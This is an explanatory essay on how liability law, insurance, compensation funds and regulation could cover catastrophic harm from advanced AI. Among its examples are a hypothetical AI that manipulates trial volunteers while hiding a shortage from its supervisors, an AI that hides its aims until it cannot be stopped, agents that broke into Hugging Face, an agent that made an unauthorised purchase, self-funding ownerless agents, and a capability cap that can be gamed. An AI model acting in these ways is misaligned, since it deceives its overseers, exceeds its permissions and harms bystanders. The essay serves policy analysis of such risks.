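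Insurance raises the limit only slightly. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. The company in the example could then pay $120 billion towards a $10 trillion disaster. Based on companies' finances in mid-2025, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion bill could well bankrupt many AI start-ups but would not bankrupt Alphabet or Microsoft.

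Trout, who works for an AI insurer, nevertheless doubts that bankruptcy is the main problem. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, because the race for customers and founders' overconfidence matter more. If this intuition is right, a larger expected bill will change companies' behaviour less than one would expect from the amount alone.

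### Making companies pay for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants companies to pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. Under his proposal, courts would apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to blasting. When a small accident reveals a much larger danger, they would also award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

*Your AI Breaks It?* by Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part instead of telling its supervisors about the shortage. Some participants suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company that released the system would pay for their injuries and also for the risk it took, since the system might have done something far worse.

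Suppose there is a 5% chance that the $100 billion company's model will cause a small accident of this kind. For the company to expect to pay for the full harm, the award has to be about

$1 billion ÷ 0.05 = $20 billion.

The company can afford this, and the $50 million safety measure is now well worth buying. But if the risk of catastrophe is 1% instead of 0.01%, the award has to be a hundred times larger.

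| | 0.01% risk of catastrophe | 1% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected payment without punitive damages | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Award needed after a small accident | About $20 billion | About $2 trillion |
| Can the company pay it? | Yes | No |

Weil's remedy therefore fails for the more dangerous model. He accepts that it depends on how many small accidents companies can expect for each catastrophe. If they can expect 1,000, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest amount that insurance could pay, but if they can expect ten, the limit is only ten times that amount. In the example, there are 500 small accidents for each catastrophe when the risk is 0.01%, but only five when it is 1%.

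#### Calculating the award

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages that each victim would receive:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could pay for. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total expected harm for which people could sue. EP measures how much precautions against the victim's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they lower that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

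Suppose the accident had a 5% chance of happening and would cost a group of patients $10 million. CT is then $500,000, and CP ÷ CT is 20. If EP equals EA, the award is about $20 billion, as before. However, Weil suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done, which here is $10 million. The award would then be $1 billion, and the company would expect to pay only $50 million. So a court needs to know how likely the accident was as well as how much harm it did.

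N is much harder to estimate. Weil would have specialists test whether a model could cause a particular catastrophe and estimate how likely that is. Courts would judge the risk by what the company knew or should have known when it trained or released the model. Even so, a small disagreement about the probability could change the award enormously. If we value each of 8.3 billion lives at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction makes N $83 billion. A one-in-100,000 chance makes it $830 billion, and a jury would probably struggle to tell which probability was right.

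#### Objections

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) expects courts' estimates to vary widely, and thinks companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. It also warns that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* concedes that legislators are more likely than courts to make these changes.

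Liability also depends on someone suing. The Hugging Face break-in is arguably the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue OpenAI. It might have sued if it had stood to win a multibillion-dollar award.

A more serious problem is that a company could prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. It might train its model not to deceive patients, for example, without fixing whatever made the model willing to deceive people. Weil would give EP a lot of weight, so that the largest awards go to victims of accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. But this would not help if a capable machine hid its aims until it could no longer be stopped, because there would be no earlier accident for which a court could award damages. Weil accepts this limit. If small accidents turn out to be unlikely, he thinks a regulator may have to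 approve AI models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

### Insurance, immunity and compensation funds

Some proposals would have insurers, the whole industry or the government cover what one company cannot pay. The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the Act encouraged private investment in nuclear power by capping each operator's liability.

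The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains how the cover works. A plant's owner has $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor:

$500 million + (95 × $158 million) = $15.5 billion.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar structure for AI, in which the government would pay for losses above the industry's share and could, in return, require companies to meet security standards or pay premiums.

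Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to worry about careless operators elsewhere. Insurers can also act as private inspectors. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, visits plants regularly and bases its prices partly on what it finds. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) hopes insurers could do the same for AI.

AI would be harder to insure. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and five of them would have to contribute $3 billion each to match what the reactor operators would pay. Keith reports that experts at a Washington panel in October 2026 said the risks would be difficult to price because the technology is changing quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. A shared weakness could lead to claims against every company at once, when each is supposed to help pay the others' claims. Also,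 $15.5 billion is only about 0.16% of $10 trillion.

Weil rejects the nuclear model because a cap on liability removes the incentive to prevent harm beyond the cap. He thinks this matters more for advanced AI than for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe and nobody knows how to do that for advanced AI.

Trout thinks that making many companies buy about $100 million of general insurance would achieve little, because the largest would insure themselves through subsidiaries. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes and bar them from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell policies much above $500 million, so Trout wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The developers would then profit from one another's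 safety research.

For risks no insurer will cover, Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, based on a survey of experts about how likely the run is to lead to disaster. To encourage honesty, the scheme would reward answers that were more common than respondents predicted, and it could ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee.

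This has one advantage over Weil's proposal: it doesn't require an accident to happen first. If the fee equalled the expected harm, the company in the example would pay $1 billion at a 0.01% risk and $100 billion at a 1% risk. It could not afford the larger fee, so it would have to make the model safer before training it. But experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of 100, so the fee would depend heavily on which experts the government asked.

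#### Immunity in exchange for audits

Another approach is to protect companies from lawsuits if they accept outside checks. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes two such bills. California's SB 813 would let private organisations, licensed by the state's attorney general, audit and certify developers. Certified developers would have a defence against claims for injury or property damage. If developers publish detailed information about their systems, the federal RISE Act would protect them from claims over errors the systems make when professionals such as doctors use them. The professionals would remain responsible for their own advice.

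The auditors would depend on developers for their income, so they might compete by being lenient. An audit could also be out of date within weeks. Haykel points out that OpenAI had safeguards against unauthorised purchases when its agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs in 2025. An auditor might well have approved those safeguards. Haykel suggests partial immunity, which could, for example, protect developers from claims by customers but not by bystanders. This limit is sensible because customers have at least chosen to use the system.

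#### Compensation without proving fault

A no-fault fund pays victims without determining who was careless. The American fund for vaccine injuries has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A fund for harm caused by AI agents might set standard payments for different kinds of loss. Such a fund could help the people whose files leaked in IMDA's example, who might not be able to prove that anyone was negligent.

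The main drawback of a compensation fund is that companies have less reason to be careful if it pays for their accidents. Trout expects national compensation funds to have the worst effect on safety of any form of insurance, and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation. If joining is voluntary, the safest companies may also stay out to avoid paying for other companies' accidents. The American fund for oil spills pays victims quickly and then tries to recover the money from whoever caused the spill, which gives companies back some of the reason to be careful.

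*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that taxpayers could also end up covering the industry's losses while its owners keep the profits. It finds more support for government funding where the state takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

| Scheme | Who pays | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The company, up to everything it owns | The harm exceeds what the company owns |
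| Punitive damages for near misses | The company | No small accident comes first |
| Insurance in layers | An insurer, then the industry, then the government | Insurers cannot price the risk, or many companies face claims at once |
| Government fees based on risk | Developers in advance, the government afterwards | Experts disagree about the risk |
| Immunity in exchange for audits | Often the victim | The audit misses the danger |
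| No-fault fund | The industry or taxpayers | Companies become less careful |

### AI systems that nobody answers for

Most of these schemes assume that someone can identify the company behind the AI. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes two situations in which this might not help. An "escaped" AI has an owner who can no longer control it, while an "orphan" AI has nobody responsible for it. For example, a programmer might build an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. If the programmer dies, the agent could keep running and cause harm years later.

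Leibo and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, compare such an agent to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the victims. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money if the law required agents to hold some. But Leibo and colleagues admit that an agent, unlike a ship, can copy itself and start again under a new identity.

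Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center classify AI systems using an approach borrowed from medieval English law on dogs, foxes and wolves. They ask how dangerous a system is and how "domesticated" it is, meaning how much someone controls it and is accountable for it. Jordi Weinstock gives examples in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

| | Someone answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
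|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock compares AI agents to animals. If a Pomeranian or a pit bull bites someone, the victim can sue its owner. Nobody owns a fox, but the damage it does is usually small. Wolves also have no owner but can do serious damage, and people in medieval England tried to exterminate them. Weinstock expects AI wolves to emerge from long chains of agents that nobody can trace back to a person. He also describes strays, which are agents that somebody set up and then forgot.

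The word "domesticated" covers both control and ownership, but a system can have one without the other. Harvard Magazine treats the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, because OpenAI's agents surprised their creators. But OpenAI owned the agents, and several parties have since sued the company. In Leibo and colleagues' terms, the agents had escaped but were not orphans. They were more like pit bulls that had slipped their leads, and an owner is responsible when that happens.

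Weinstock proposes digital collars that show who owns an agent and what the agent may do. A bank could refuse to deal with any agent that had no collar, and an online shop could let such an agent browse but not buy. A considerable advantage is that this does not depend on the agent being willing to obey the law. However, an agent that can break into servers may also be able to steal a collar. A further check by the companies that rent out computing power would help, since an agent that lost its servers could not keep running.

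Weinstock also suggests letting people sue ownerless agents as they sue companies. Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), objects that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom courts can question, prosecute and replace. An ownerless agent has no such officeholder. A compensation fund, which Weinstock also mentions, would be more useful to victims because they could claim without finding anyone to sue.

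### Rules that apply before any harm

Damages are little use against an AI that nobody can stop, so the law would have to act before anyone released it. In 2024, Matthew van der Merwe and two colleagues argued that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* because liability makes companies bear the costs of the risks they create. But even he would turn to regulators if catastrophes came without warning.

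Three American states have passed laws that regulate the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises them, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) adds that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. The table compares these laws with two proposals.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
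| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut down a model, and do so if the government orders it | No, it is a bill in Congress |
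| Altman and Brockman's limits | Show adequate safeguards before AI exceeds human ability by more than an agreed amount | No, it is a proposal to other companies |

The state laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Those disclosures would help a victim show what a company knew, and could help insurers set prices. But the penalty for a first violation in New York is at most $1 million, or 0.001% of the $100 billion company's value.

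The AI Kill Switch Act would go further by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). It would generally cover models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that ignored an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. That is enough to matter to most developers, and the government could act before anyone was hurt.

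A shutdown order works only if the company can find every running copy, which OpenAI at first failed to do with its research models in July. The bill would at least require companies to build the necessary controls in advance. Like the Senate bills on liability, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on the abilities of AI itself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on a series of limits and raise them over time, and a company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. This would address the machine that gives no warning, since a company would have to justify its safeguards before building it.

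The difficulty is measuring ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. A developer could then stay under the limit while its model became harder to control. The limits are also voluntary, so a developer could ignore them without breaking any law.
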